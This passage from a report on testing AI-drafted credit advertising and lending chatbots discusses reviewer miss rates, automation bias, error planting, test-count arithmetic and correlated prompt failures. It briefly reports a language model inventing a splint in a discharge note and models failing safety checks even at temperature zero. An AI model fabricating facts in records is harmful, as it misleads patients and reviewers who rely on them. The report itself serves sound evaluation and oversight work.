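A second problem is that people tend to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern. If the effect carries over to reading, people will miss a larger share of unlawful offers as the drafting system improves and such offers become rarer. It may not carry over, because searching an image is not much like reading an advertisement. In several experiments,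 the effect also appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and compliance staff rarely get that feedback.

Medical notes are closer to credit offers because the reviewer reads and corrects a draft. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Violations in credit advertising are often omissions, which is a strong reason to have code insert the disclosures and have people judge the overall impression.

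Invented details are easier to spot, though not for every reviewer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one fabrication in an audit of 50 hospital discharge notes, a splint nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it and the least experienced left it in, but one case can't establish a rate.

A reviewer who sees the checker's verdict first may follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A lender can reduce this effect by asking reviewers for their own decision before showing them the checker's.

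A lender can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people still catch them. A lender might delete the $360 line from one offer in fifty and use code to stop the altered copy from going out. If a reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted faults, the estimated recall is 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Planting may also improve performance, because it makes faults less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short blocks with many targets, and feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets afterwards.

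### How many clean tests are enough?

If a lender runs n independent tests of the whole system and finds no unlawful offers, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same calculation applies to an audit of chatbot conversations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Unlawful offers in a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
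| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |

The last column is the number of messages multiplied by the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

Even 30,000 tests may not be enough to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. A system that errs once in 20,000 offers, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to err only about once in 585,000 offers. A lender should therefore plan a larger test that allows for a few failures.

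Someone also has to check the results for violations. Two lawyers who each spent five minutes on every offer would need 5,000 hours between them for 30,000 offers. An automatic checker is cheaper, but if it finds only two-thirds of violations, the lender needs 45,000 clean results to support the same conclusion. The higher figure assumes that the checker misses violations at random. If it never flags sentences like "You won't pay us a cent until your first monthly payment", running more tests won't reveal those violations.

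*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to use far fewer tests. The researchers measure how probable an unwanted reply is for each test request, even if the reply never appears, and use these probabilities to forecast the worst case among many more requests. This could help a lender find its riskiest requests early, provided the test requests resemble what borrowers ask.

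### One faulty prompt

The figure of 3/n depends on independent tests, and drafts from the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose the lender tests 300 marketing requests with 100 drafts each. If one request gives the wrong product type, as when a marketer reuses "no closing costs" for a home equity line, most of its 100 drafts will probably be unlawful. A standard correction gives the number of independent tests that the drafts are worth:

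effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of drafts per request, and ρ measures how strongly results are correlated among drafts from the same request, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 30,000 drafts, 100 per request and a ρ of 0.5, the test is as informative as one with about 594 independent drafts. If no draft fails, the test shows a failure rate below about 1 in 200, whereas 30,000 independent drafts would show one below 1 in 10,000.

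The lender would learn more from 3,000 requests with ten drafts each. It should still keep some repeats, because a prompt that passes once can fail later. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

Shared errors also make the average number of unlawful messages a poor guide to what any one campaign will contain. A campaign might send a million messages, 10,000 from each of 100 prompts. If each message independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unlawful, nearly every campaign will contain about 100 unlawful messages. If instead each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty and making all its messages unlawful, the average is still 100, but about 99 campaigns in 100 will contain none and the other will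 contain 10,000. The second pattern does more damage when it occurs, but it is much easier to prevent because a person can check one message from each prompt by reading only 100 messages.

Test results also go out of date. Gibert and colleagues had Claude Sonnet score the same 17 presentations twice, five days apart, and the average fell from 86.8 to 73.8. They could not identify the cause, and the settings, the tools or the version of the model may all have changed. A lender's checker could shift too and start passing offers it used to block, so a new version of a model needs a new test, even if the name is the same. If a product's fee rises from 3% to 5%, the calculator will update the APR, but "our small fee" in the model's prose may no longer be fair. After a change in the law, the old tests may mark wrong answers as correct. A lender that changed something every month would need 360,000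 clean tests a year to keep its claim of 1 in 10,000.

### What fixed wording gives up

A lender can avoid most of this arithmetic if lawyers write every offer in full and the model only chooses among them. If there are 40 offers, a person can read them all. The model then can't write an unlawful sentence, but it can still pick the wrong offer, for instance by answering a question about a credit card with a loan offer.

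A chatbot that only recites approved text can't answer every borrower's questions about a loan. A borrower who asks "Why is the APR 16.7% if the rate is 15%?" needs to hear that she will pay interest on $12,000 but receive only $11,640. Lawyers can prepare that answer because many borrowers will ask the same question, but they can't prepare one for a borrower who is paid every other Friday, has $900 saved and wants to know whether the payments will fit her budget. Handschuh and colleagues accept that their strictest design can't combine several passages in one answer. In Britain, a firm whose chatbot only recites approved text may also fall short of the Consumer Duty.

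In mass email, a lender loses little by using fixed wording, because it knows too little about each reader's questions to explain much. The choice is harder in a chat, where explanations are most useful but nobody reviews them before the borrower sees them. One compromise is to fix the offer and its disclosures, keep them on the screen, and let the model explain them in its own words while code blocks any figure that isn't in the record. A true but misleading sentence could still get through. A more cautious lender could start with only approved answers, log the questions they don't cover, and have lawyers write answers to the most common ones. Borrowers with unusual questions would have to wait for a member of staff.
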